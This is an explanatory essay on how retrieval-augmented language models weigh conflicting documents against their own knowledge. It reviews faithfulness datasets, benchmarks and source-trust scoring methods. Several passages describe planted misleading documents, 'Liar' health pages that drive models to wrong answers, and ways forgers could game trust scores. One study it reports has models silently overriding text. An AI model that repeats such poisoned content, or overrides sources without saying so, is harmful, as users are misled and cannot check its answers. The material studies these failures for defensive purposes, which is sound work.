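Ju and colleagues' dataset, released in April 2026, is meant for training models, whereas FaithEval only tests them. They took questions, passages and answers from two standard collections. Their software finds the name, date or number in the passage that answers the question, picks another of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and substitutes it throughout. The replacement is then treated as the correct answer. This produced 99,094 examples. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous. In another,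 the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox.

The automatic checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one gone, but they don't test whether the result is plausible. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some of the substitutions aren't. "Amritsar, Illinois" is an implausibility cue, and the answer that earns the reward is the one that disregards it. If a model rejects a share *f* of the documents in this dataset, its accuracy can be at most

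$$1 - f$$

because the document's answer is always the one marked correct. The best policy is therefore to reject nothing. No amount of such data could teach a model to tell good documents from bad ones, since none of the documents count as bad.

The data rewards this by design, but whether any deployed assistant has learned it is a separate question. Ju and colleagues list the dataset, the software, the bank of names and an analysis as their contributions, but no trained model. The existence of a public dataset is also not evidence that OpenAI or Google trains on anything like it.

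Training can also teach something the designers didn't intend. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained four small models to answer when a passage contained enough information and to abstain when it didn't. When the two kinds of passage came from different datasets, the models seemed to decide by recognising the dataset. Pairing each question with both kinds of passage worked better in most cases. A model trained on edited encyclopaedia paragraphs might similarly learn to follow text that looks like an encyclopaedia. This could make it more gullible about a well-presented hoax, though not about forum posts.

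Pressure to follow the text may also make models worse readers. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary small models with versions that used special prompts, or changes to how the model picks its words, to favour the document:

| Dataset | Method | Clung to memory | Took the wrong detail from the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | None | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| MuSiQue | Prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
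| MuSiQue | Changed word choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD | None | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD | Prompting | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD | Changed word choice | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Only prompting on MuSiQue clearly reduced the total. Zhang and colleagues think the methods suppress the knowledge a model needs to understand a passage. These methods don't involve training, so the results are indirect evidence about what training on swapped facts would do.

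The most direct evidence about modern training suggests the opposite. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which the documents assert false or harmful claims. Better models were less faithful to these documents, which the paper attributes to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. If this is right, current training makes assistants less credulous about such documents overall, whatever effect faithfulness data has on its own. The paper treats the trend as a failure because the models override the text without saying so. That criticism is fair when someone asks what a document says, but someone who asks whether a treatment works might welcome the override.

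### From Miami to Miameme

Wu and colleagues did an early study of how far a document can depart from a model's knowledge before the model rejects it. They used 1,294 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and changed that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They replaced each name with three increasingly absurd alternatives. Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

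The models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the truth and the more confident they had been of their own answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in that confidence, acceptance fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. So even in 2024, models responded to the plausibility of a document's content roughly as a sensible reader would. Such a reader might think a record that is slightly off is newer than their own information, but probably wouldn't think so of one that is ten times too large.

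The response was far too weak, however. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%, averaged over all the alterations. These rates are out of date, since newer models have replaced all six that Wu and colleagues tested. But the study is still useful for judging how much a model should doubt its documents, because it measured both how often models followed a wrong document and how often they rejected a right one.

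### When doubt pays

Consider only the cases in which a document and the model's memory give different answers. Let *q* be the share of those documents that are right, *h* the rate at which the model discounts the wrong ones, and *f* the rate at which it discounts the right ones. Discounting a document here means answering from memory. If the model's memory is right whenever the document is wrong, its accuracy is

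$$A = q(1-f) + (1-q)h$$

The first term covers correct documents that the model accepts, and the second covers incorrect ones that it rejects. A model that always follows the document has *h* = *f* = 0, so its accuracy is *q*.

Suppose that 95% of conflicting documents are right, and a sceptical model catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones. Its accuracy is 85.5% + 4% = 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% it would get by trusting every document. If it rejected only 2% of the right ones, its accuracy would be 97.1%. The rate of wrongly rejected documents matters so much because right documents outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

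Doubt beats blind trust when *A* is greater than *q*, which simplifies to

$$(1-q)h > qf, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{h}{h+f}$$

With *h* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.95, *f* has to be below about 0.042. The published results from *ClashEval* allow the same calculation for real models:

| Model (2024) | Kept its right answer against a wrong document (*h*) | Kept its wrong answer against a right document (*f*) | Doubt pays if *q* is below |
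|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 4.2% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 5.1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 4.1% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 7.4% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 4.1% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 5.7% | 81% |

If 95% of conflicting documents were right, all of these models would have done better by always following the document. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory, on the assumption that a model that always trusted the document would misread passages just as often. Counting those answers as cases of wrongly doubting the document would lower the thresholds, to 86% for Claude Opus.

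Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that used GPT-4o's answer from memory whenever the model was relatively more confident in it. This cut their measure of bias towards wrong documents from 0.304 to 0.107 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also quadrupled the opposite bias, from 0.021 to 0.085. By the formula, the correction helps overall only if fewer than about three-quarters of conflicting documents are right. Wu and colleagues warn that their test contains many more errors than real documents do, so a method that improves the test score could make an ordinary assistant worse.

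### Looser assumptions

The formula flatters the sceptic by assuming that its memory is right whenever the document is wrong. If memory is right in only a share *p* of those cases, the second term becomes

$$(1-q)hp$$

and doubt has to be more accurate to pay. In the example with *f* at 0.02, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy from 0.971 to 0.951, which is barely better than blind trust. For an invented disease, *p* depends on whether the model falls back on "I know of no such condition" or makes something up.

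The value of *q* is also easy to overestimate, because it isn't the reliability of the whole collection. Documents that agree with the model don't enter into it. Suppose that documents are right at a rate *r* and the model's memory at a rate *m*, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. Right documents then conflict with the model only when the model is wrong, while wrong documents always conflict with it:

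$$q = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)}$$

If a collection is 99% accurate, its documents are right in 98% of their conflicts with a model that knows half the answers, 91% with one that knows 90%, and about 50% with one that knows 99%. A model that knows as much as its documents should therefore treat a conflict as a toss-up. This may partly explain why better models follow false documents less. It also means that the same assistant should follow its documents less closely on school science than on this morning's news.

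Warning signs lower *q* as well. Hardly any documents that thank Starfleet Academy for the use of its laboratory are right, so a model with the same *h* of 0.8 and *f* of 0.1 would gain a lot by doubting them. The trade-off is severe only when the model applies the same level of doubt to every document.

Finally, the two kinds of error may not cost the same. Let *B* be the cost of repeating a false claim and *G* the cost of rejecting a true one. Doubt then pays when

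$$\frac{B}{G} > \frac{qf}{(1-q)hp}$$

In the example where scepticism was less accurate than blind trust, with *p* at 1, the right-hand side is about 2.4. So a developer who thought repeating a falsehood was more than 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a truth should prefer the sceptical model despite its lower accuracy. Quack cures probably meet this condition. Medicine as a whole may not, because a model that rejects a new drug safety warning for contradicting its training could do as much harm as one that repeats a false claim.

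### Permission to disagree

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 much newer systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without documents. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the system switched to that answer. They also varied the instructions. The strict version made the documents the main source of truth and told the model to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft version told it to prefer its own knowledge when documents conflicted with well-known facts.

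One passage shows the difference. A Llama model that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents switched to "Uncharted" under the strict instruction, but kept "Tomb Raider" under the soft one. These are some of the rates at which systems adopted the wrong answer on English medical exam questions:

| System | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
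| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| REDSearcher | 46.8% | 35.2% |
| Search-R1 | 52.6% | 43.8% |

Across three sets of general questions, the wording of the prompt made an average difference of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, and models always did worse with the strict version. This is unsurprising, because in the strict version models are instructed to do what is being counted. More surprisingly, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer only about a fifth of the time when told to follow documents that seemed mistaken. Evidently, training has not made the strongest systems obedient. But about one time in ten, they dropped answers they had just shown they knew, even when they were allowed to disagree with the documents.

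The last two systems in the table are search agents, which their developers trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to look things up. As a group, they were the most easily misled, and permission to disagree helped them least on the medical questions. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that learning to rely on documents makes a model credulous, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the systems differ in other ways too. A fair test would compare each agent with the model its developers started from, on both right and wrong documents.

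The soft instruction seems to make models adopt fewer wrong answers with little or no loss of accuracy. On trivia questions with unaltered documents, average accuracy under the two instructions differed by no more than half a percentage point in any group of systems. In a separate check on 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues measured how often models given a correct document corrected answers they had got wrong without documents. Llama-3-8B corrected 72.4% of these answers under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one, while Qwen3-8B corrected 72.9% and 73.0%. The soft instruction reduced the rate at which the two models adopted wrong answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points, respectively.

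But when most documents are right, even a small loss in correcting mistakes can outweigh a large fall in adopted errors. The check was small enough that Qwen's margin of error allows for the strict instruction to be up to 1.8 points better at correcting mistakes. If 95% of conflicting documents were right, a loss of that size would lower overall accuracy by 1.7 points, while the 9.7-point fall in adopted errors would raise it by only 0.5. Trivia and exam questions also have stable answers, so a model's memory is more trustworthy on them than it would be on current events.

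### A single page of health advice

The models look much more credulous in Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They asked about 49 treatments, such as whether duct tape removes warts, and gave the model one document at a time. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages as helpful or harmful. The researchers added pages written by language models to mislead, of which the most effective type, called "Liar", argued for the wrong answer from scratch. These are the rates of correct answers to neutrally worded questions:

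| Model and topic | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | "Liar" page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, general health | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1, general health | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |

On general health, a single invented page took GPT-5 from mostly right to almost always wrong. Retrieval can therefore do more harm than good if enough pages are bad. If *a*₀ is a model's accuracy without documents, *a*₊ its accuracy with a helpful page and *a*₋ its accuracy with a bad one, then reading one page beats reading none when the share of helpful pages exceeds

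$$\frac{a_0 - a_-}{a_+ - a_-}$$

For GPT-5 on general health, the threshold is 69% when the bad pages are ordinary harmful ones and 82% when they are "Liar" pages. For GPT-4.1, the thresholds are 85% and 90%. All four are rough because accuracy without documents was measured on only 27 questions.

Several differences could explain why GPT-5 did so much worse here than GPT-5.6 in Zhou's tests. The "Liar" pages argue for the wrong answer throughout, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed one statement. A model is probably also less sure about duct tape than about an exam question it has just answered correctly. And the health study classified each answer by the side it took, so a model that accurately reported what a misleading page recommended could be counted as misled.

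A second document helped considerably. When the user's wording already leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with a "Liar" page alone. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when it came before the "Liar" page and 45.0% when it came after. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, the model often reached 100%. This suggests that the models weighed the evidence they received but gave too little weight to what they already knew. That failure is especially harmful in a data void, where nothing else contradicts the hoax.

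The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims, although they could correctly answer about as many questions on both topics on their own. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 in training. The two sets of pages came from different sources, which might account for some of the gap. But the "Liar" pages were made in the same way for both topics, and GPT-5 still did far better against the ones about COVID-19. If the suggestion is right, training can raise resistance to bad documents as well as lower it, though perhaps only one topic at a time.

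### Following and judging

The argument for following documents holds even when some of them are wrong. Users can open a cited page and check whether the answer matches it, but they can't check a model's memory. A company can also correct a mistake in its handbook once and fix every future answer, provided that the assistant follows the handbook. An assistant that silently substitutes its own view undermines both benefits. Models also raise too many objections, as they did in Pradhan and Goley's statistical reviews, and the formula heavily penalizes a high *f*.

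The argument for judging sources is strongest on the open web, where *q* isn't fixed. An assistant that believes everything is exactly as accurate as the pages it finds, and anyone who knows this can write a page for it, as Germain did with his hot dogs. Blind trust therefore encourages people to publish false pages. Users who ask whether toothpaste cures pimples also want to know whether it does, and would feel cheated if told that the answer faithfully reflected a bad page.

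Each side seems right about a different setting. Following documents by default makes sense when they come from a maintained private collection, and judging them makes sense when a model answers a health question from unknown websites. In either setting, a benchmark or training set that gives full marks for repeating a falsehood is harder to defend, because the model could attribute the claim to its source and add that it looks wrong. Later methods try to teach models to do both, but even a crude warning can improve the trade-off. Suppose that a warning on a sound document does a tenth of the harm of rejecting it, and that a warning on a false document prevents half the harm of repeating it. If the sceptic who rejected 10% of good documents attached warnings instead, this would be worthwhile as long as repeating a falsehood was at least about half as harmful as rejecting a truth, rather than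 2.4 times as harmful.

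## Can documents be scored for trust before the model reads them?

Developers can also try to deal with bad documents before the model sees them. Software gives each document a trust weight, a number that raises or lowers its effect according to its estimated reliability, and uses the weights to decide what goes into the prompt. Accurate weights are hard to get, but with them it matters less that models often notice a warning sign and fail to act on it.

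### Reliability from agreement

The idea of scoring sources for trust is older than today's language models. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) defines truth discovery as combining conflicting data from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is. The reasoning is circular because a source is reliable if it states true facts, and a fact is more likely to be true if reliable sources state it. Software therefore starts with a guess about how reliable each source is and improves it in rounds.

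Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, did this at Google for a large part of the web. Their programs extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. A source's accuracy, *A*, is the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. In the simplest version of the method, a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of *n* false values. If sources are independent, each source that backs a value then multiplies its odds against any rival by

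$$\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

The software first assumes that every source has an accuracy of 0.8. With *n* = 10, each page multiplies the odds of its claim by 40. If four pages say that Obama is American and two say he is Kenyan, the odds that he is American are 40⁴ to 40², or 1,600 to 1. The software then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability that its facts are right, so the two mistaken pages also have less influence over other facts. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The full version also estimates how often the extraction programs misread a page, so that a site doesn't lose trust because of their mistakes.

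The resulting scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Dong and colleagues also manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forums often scored low, which is encouraging because forum jokes led Google's AI Overviews to recommend glue on pizza.

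Agreement alone was much worse at separating true claims from false ones than agreement combined with some known facts. When the researchers used Freebase, a public database, to set the starting accuracies, a standard measure of this separation rose from 0.439 to 0.693. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so part of that gain may be circular.

A hoax with no competition defeats the method. Suppose that bixonimania's two blog posts and two preprints are the only pages that name a cause for the disease, and that all four say blue light. The probability that they are right comes out as

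$$\frac{40^4}{40^4 + 10} \approx 0.999996$$

and the estimated accuracy of each page rises from 0.8 to almost 1. The formula can't conclude that the disease doesn't exist, because it assumes that one of the possible causes is correct. It also treats four documents by one team as four independent witnesses. Some methods try to correct this. Fang (2017), in *SmartMTD*, for example, models the relations between sources to detect malicious agreement. But Dong and colleagues described detecting copies among billions of web sources as an open problem.

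### Votes between sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a retrieval system called RA-RAG around a similar loop. Before any user asks a question, the system compares its sources on a set of test questions:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, a language model answers from each source's documents separately, or says that it doesn't know. The answer with the largest total weight wins.
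3. Each source's reliability *w* becomes the share of its answers that matched the winners. Its new weight is *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system finds the most reliable sources with relevant documents and holds the same kind of vote. In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* would start. Two sources said November 2018, one correctly said November 2017, and three had no answer. Counting the votes equally would have given the wrong date. But the two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of 1.48 in a vote with six sources, while the correct source had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

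Most of the tests used simulated sources. In the harshest one, nine sources were each right either 90% or 10% of the time. Ordinary majority voting got much worse once more than four of the nine were bad, while RA-RAG held up well. RA-RAG's result probably depends on the bad sources contradicting one another. If most of the sources were bad and always gave the same false answers, they would usually win the first vote, and each later round would increase their weight.

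The system also takes little compute to run on many sources. With 1,000 sources, consulting only the four most reliable ones that had relevant documents cut the text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were chosen without checking whether they had relevant documents.

Hwang and colleagues then estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. They used a model to search Google News for each claim from these sources and judge whether it was true.

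| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual share of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| News account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are close, but the test was favourable to the method. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so a news search could have found articles reporting the verdicts. The model judged more than 93% of the politicians' claims correctly, but only 79.5% of those from the news account, whose posts were recent. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references. A newly invented disease is an extreme example of such a topic.

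### Fixed weights for each kind of source

A simpler method is for a person to decide in advance how much each kind of source deserves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon calculate

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

where sim is the usual similarity between query *q* and document *d*, and *λ* is a fixed weight for the document's source type *s*. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The system first finds the 15 most similar documents, then keeps the five with the highest scores.

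Suppose a user asks why their eyelids have turned pink after a week of screen work. The similarities below are invented, but the weights are as published.

| Document | Source type | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax blog post | Blog | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Hoax preprint | Unknown | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Forum post on tired eyes | User-generated | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Health ministry page on conjunctivitis | Government | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
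| Review of eyelid inflammation | Peer-reviewed | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

If the prompt has room for two documents, ranking by similarity alone would select both hoax documents, while ranking by the weighted score would select the ministry page and the review. But the published list has no entry for preprints, so the result depends on how the software classifies them. If it labelled the hoax preprint as peer-reviewed, the preprint would score 0.78, the highest in the table.

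Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 of the 50 results. This is surprising because the researchers defined relevance by topic alone, and a source's type contains no information about a document's topic. The relevant documents in this small collection must have tended to come from highly weighted sources, which may not be true elsewhere.

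The method did little to keep out the planted fakes. Their share of the top five results fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of 50 places to 14. The number of fakes fell for four questions, stayed the same for four, and rose for two. All the fakes carried honest labels such as "AI-generated", so they should have been easy to filter out.

### When every result is weak

Reranking can't help when all the results come from the same weak source. If documents 1 and 2 share a weight *λ* greater than zero, then

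$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d_1) > \lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d_2) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{sim}(q,d_1) > \text{sim}(q,d_2)$$

so the order stays the same whether *λ* is 0.5 or 0.01. A search for "bixonimania" that returned only the team's blog posts would send the same posts to the model as before. Weights from agreement have the same problem, since a vote with one candidate has only one possible winner.

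What helps is an absolute threshold. The system discards every document below some minimum weight and, if none is left, says that it has found no reliable source. Researchers call this the reject option, and *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that it trades coverage against error and is most valuable where errors are costly. If *B* is again the cost of repeating a false claim, *G* is the cost of withholding a true one, and *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the assistant should answer only when

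$$p > \frac{B}{B+G}$$

If repeating a falsehood is four times as harmful as withholding a truth, the threshold is 0.8. This threshold only works if *p* is a real probability. A blog's weight of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the claims on blogs are true, so developers who use such weights have to set the threshold by trial and error.

Refusing to answer also makes an assistant less useful, as an Icelandic public service for questions about the European Union found before its relaunch in 2026. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* compared answers from the service's own articles with answers from web search. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the question, and the model said so when they didn't. Web search answered far more questions, but experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed.

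### Closeness to other documents

Truth discovery needs to know which source each document comes from. CrEst, a method by Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, uses only the retrieved texts. It assumes that credible documents resemble one another, so a document close to most of the others is probably credible. The software turns each document into a vector and imagines an unseen "true" document whose vector is near most of them. If *δ* is the squared distance between two documents, the estimated squared distance from document *i* to the true one is

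$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right)$$

for any two other documents *j* and *k*. The credibility score is 1 divided by this distance.

Suppose that documents 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart and that both are 0.9 from document 3. The first two are then 0.1 from the imagined truth and score 10, while the third is 0.8 away and scores 1.25. This is the right result if documents 1 and 2 are honest and document 3 is a hoax, but if the same hoaxer wrote the first two and the third is honest, the honest one gets the low score. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but consider this rare. That may be true for ordinary questions, but in a data void it is normal for most of the documents to be unreliable.

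One version of CrEst writes the scores into the prompt as labels. It generates an answer with the scores from each of several vector models, then keeps the answer most similar to the others. A second version changes the model's internal attention to each document. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions for the first version, ordinary RAG and InstructRAG. InstructRAG prompts the model to reason about each document's relevance.

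| Model | Questions | Ordinary RAG | InstructRAG | CrEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 43.0 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | HotpotQA | 45.6 | 64.8 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | PopQA | 57.5 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 7B | HotpotQA | 26.6 | 25.6 | 22.6 |
| Gemma 7B | PopQA | 48.8 | 36.5 | 70.3 |

CrEst usually beat ordinary RAG, but on Mistral Nemo it was well behind InstructRAG. It is also doubtful whether these tests measure credibility, because the documents came from ordinary searches and counted as good if they contained the answer. CrEst may mainly have been picking out relevant text. Another test planted errors by replacing the correct answer in 20–80% of the documents with another word of the same kind. As the share of altered documents grew, the distances between good and bad documents became more alike and the method worked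 less well. This is expected, since changing one word hardly changes a document's vector.

### Perfect scores and a model's scores

A developer could instead ask a language model to judge each document. ReliableRAG, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, does this for individual facts, because a mostly sound document can contain one false claim. It works in four steps:

1. A model breaks each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object.
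2. A second model checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds, then gives the fact a credibility score from 0 to 10.
3. When a question arrives, the system ranks the facts by a weighted average of relevance and credibility, with 40% of the weight on relevance.
4. A model links the best facts into chains of reasoning, which replace the original documents in the prompt.

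The test questions require several facts each. For example, one asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use as its mascot. The answer is Donald Duck, but a planted document says, "contrary to popular belief", that it was Mickey Mouse. Jiang and colleagues ran the system once with perfect scores, where they simply told it which documents were fake, and once with scores from a model. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on three sets of 1,000 questions:

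| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 18.9 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary RAG, no fakes | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG, one fake per question | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Excluding low-scoring documents, model's scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, model's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, perfect scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

Improving the trust scores seems more valuable than finding better ways to use them. On HotPotQA, a single fake document removed almost all the benefit of retrieval. Excluding suspicious documents based on the model's scores recovered most of the loss, and using facts and chains added only 1.7 percentage points more. Perfect scores would have added another 13.1 points. On the other two sets, the chains helped more, but the gap between results with the model's scores and with perfect scores was still larger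 than the gain over exclusion. A version of ReliableRAG that put the original documents back into the prompt did worse than exclusion on HotPotQA, at 32.3%, when it used the model's scores.

The scoring model, GLM-4-Flash, was better at judging whole documents than single facts. If it rated a random genuine document and a random fake, the genuine one would score higher about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. For single facts, the figure was 67%. Part of the difference arises because fake documents also contain true statements. These were still labeled as coming from a fake, so the model was marked down for correctly scoring them highly. But a short fact also contains less evidence to judge it by.

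The scoring model is instructed to rely on its internal knowledge, so it may judge a true report of something new to be false and keep it from the answering model. But judging is the scoring model's only task, which should help it detect flaws that the answering model would miss.

Even so, asking a model about trustworthiness can change very little. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims, marks which documents support and contradict each claim, and asks the model to answer again in light of the conflicts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. Having a model first assess how trustworthy each document was raised accuracy to 85.19%, a difference of one or two answers on a test of roughly 800 questions. Liu and colleagues present this as a lightweight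 preliminary experiment, so a more careful trust step might do better.

Models may rate trust poorly because they confuse reliability with popularity. In 670,000 trials on 13 models, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models barely adjusted their beliefs to a source's reliability and gave about twice as much weight to its popularity. Popularity is a poor guide to reliability, as the gossip sites in Google's study showed. Some simple instructions, including telling the models to rate the source first, improved some aspects of their judgement.

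### Who sets the scores

Users can supply some of the information that agreement can't. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, link documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other, then spread users' feedback along the links. Each document *i* gets a trust score *τ* between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the scores that minimise

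$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{contradict}} w_{ij}(\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2 + \lambda_f \sum_{\text{feedback}} (\tau_i - y_i)^2$$

The first term pulls together the scores of documents that agree or share a source, and the second pushes apart the scores of documents that contradict each other. In both, *w* is the software's confidence in the link. In the third, *y* is close to 1 for a document that users marked reliable and close to 0 for one they marked unreliable, and *λ*𝒻 sets how much this feedback counts. Without feedback, scores of 1 and 0 for two contradictory documents fit as well as 0 and 1, so the links alone aren't enough to tell which document is right.

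This could work well against a hoax like bixonimania. If one reader noticed the thanks to Starfleet Academy and reported the paper, the links would also lower the scores of the team's other documents. Li and Chen report better retrieval and more correct answers than with competing methods, but their test made the task easier. Two of their three datasets had no information about sources, so they invented sources by grouping documents, and never mixed true and false documents in a group. A complaint about one false document therefore counted against only other false documents. Real websites don't separate true and false documents so neatly, and a hoaxer can also open many accounts to vote for a page. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* notes that reputation systems are vulnerable to this kind of identity attack.

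Experts can choose trusted sources instead, but their choices have to be enforced. The Icelandic service gave its model a list of preferred websites from a doctoral student's fact-checking project. In a controlled comparison, adding the list to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Filtering the results before the model reads them would enforce the list, but it would also give whoever writes the list a kind of editorial control. The Icelandic researchers are wary of this, because a public body that restricts sources may also restrict access to information. Their caution seems right for a political question such as EU membership, but less persuasive for a medical one such as pink eyelids, where health authorities and hospitals agree on most of the basics.

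A single score per source may also be too coarse. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a source's reliability can differ significantly between subjects. The geology company that republished satire about eating rocks might deserve a high score for geology but a low one for dietary advice.

### Newcomers, minorities and forgeries

A source with no record still needs a starting score. Google's method started every site at 0.8, whereas Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources 0.35, less than a forum post. Because similarity can't exceed 1, an unknown source can never score above 0.35 in their system. Any peer-reviewed article with a similarity above 0.37 would outrank it, even if the article was barely on topic and the unknown source answered the question perfectly. Few sites have a record to judge. In Google's data, software could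 score only 5.6 million of 26 million websites.

Methods based on agreement also penalize a source that is right when most others are wrong. In Google's formula, with *n* = 10, a source with an accuracy of 0.99 multiplies the odds of its claim by 990. Three sources with accuracies of 0.8 multiply the odds of a rival claim by 64,000, so the rival claim wins. If two of the three had copied the third, they should count as one source with a factor of 40, and the accurate source's claim should win by about 25 to 1. A small specialist site that corrects a widely copied error could therefore have its claim rejected and its accuracy score lowered.

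Forgers can exploit the same rules. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that fakes with false labels were harder to keep out than honestly labelled ones. An optional part of their system makes this worse in principle, because it raises a document's weight according to the weights of its three nearest neighbours. A fake forum post with a weight of 0.40, written to resemble three peer-reviewed papers with a similarity of 0.9 to each, would rise to

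$$0.40 + 0.10 \times 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.66$$

while the papers could rise only from 0.95 to the maximum of 1.

A patient forger could also earn a good score. A site that copied 999 true facts from an encyclopaedia and added one lie would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Google's researchers saw a harmless version of this problem when they checked 100 high-scoring sites. Twelve didn't have enough non-trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its score until somebody updates it. Fixed weights for source types are especially easy to exploit because they don't depend on the text, so a paper in a peer-reviewed journal would keep its weight of 0.95 even if it thanked the fictional Starfleet Academy for the laboratory.

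## Can a model be taught to read its sources more critically?

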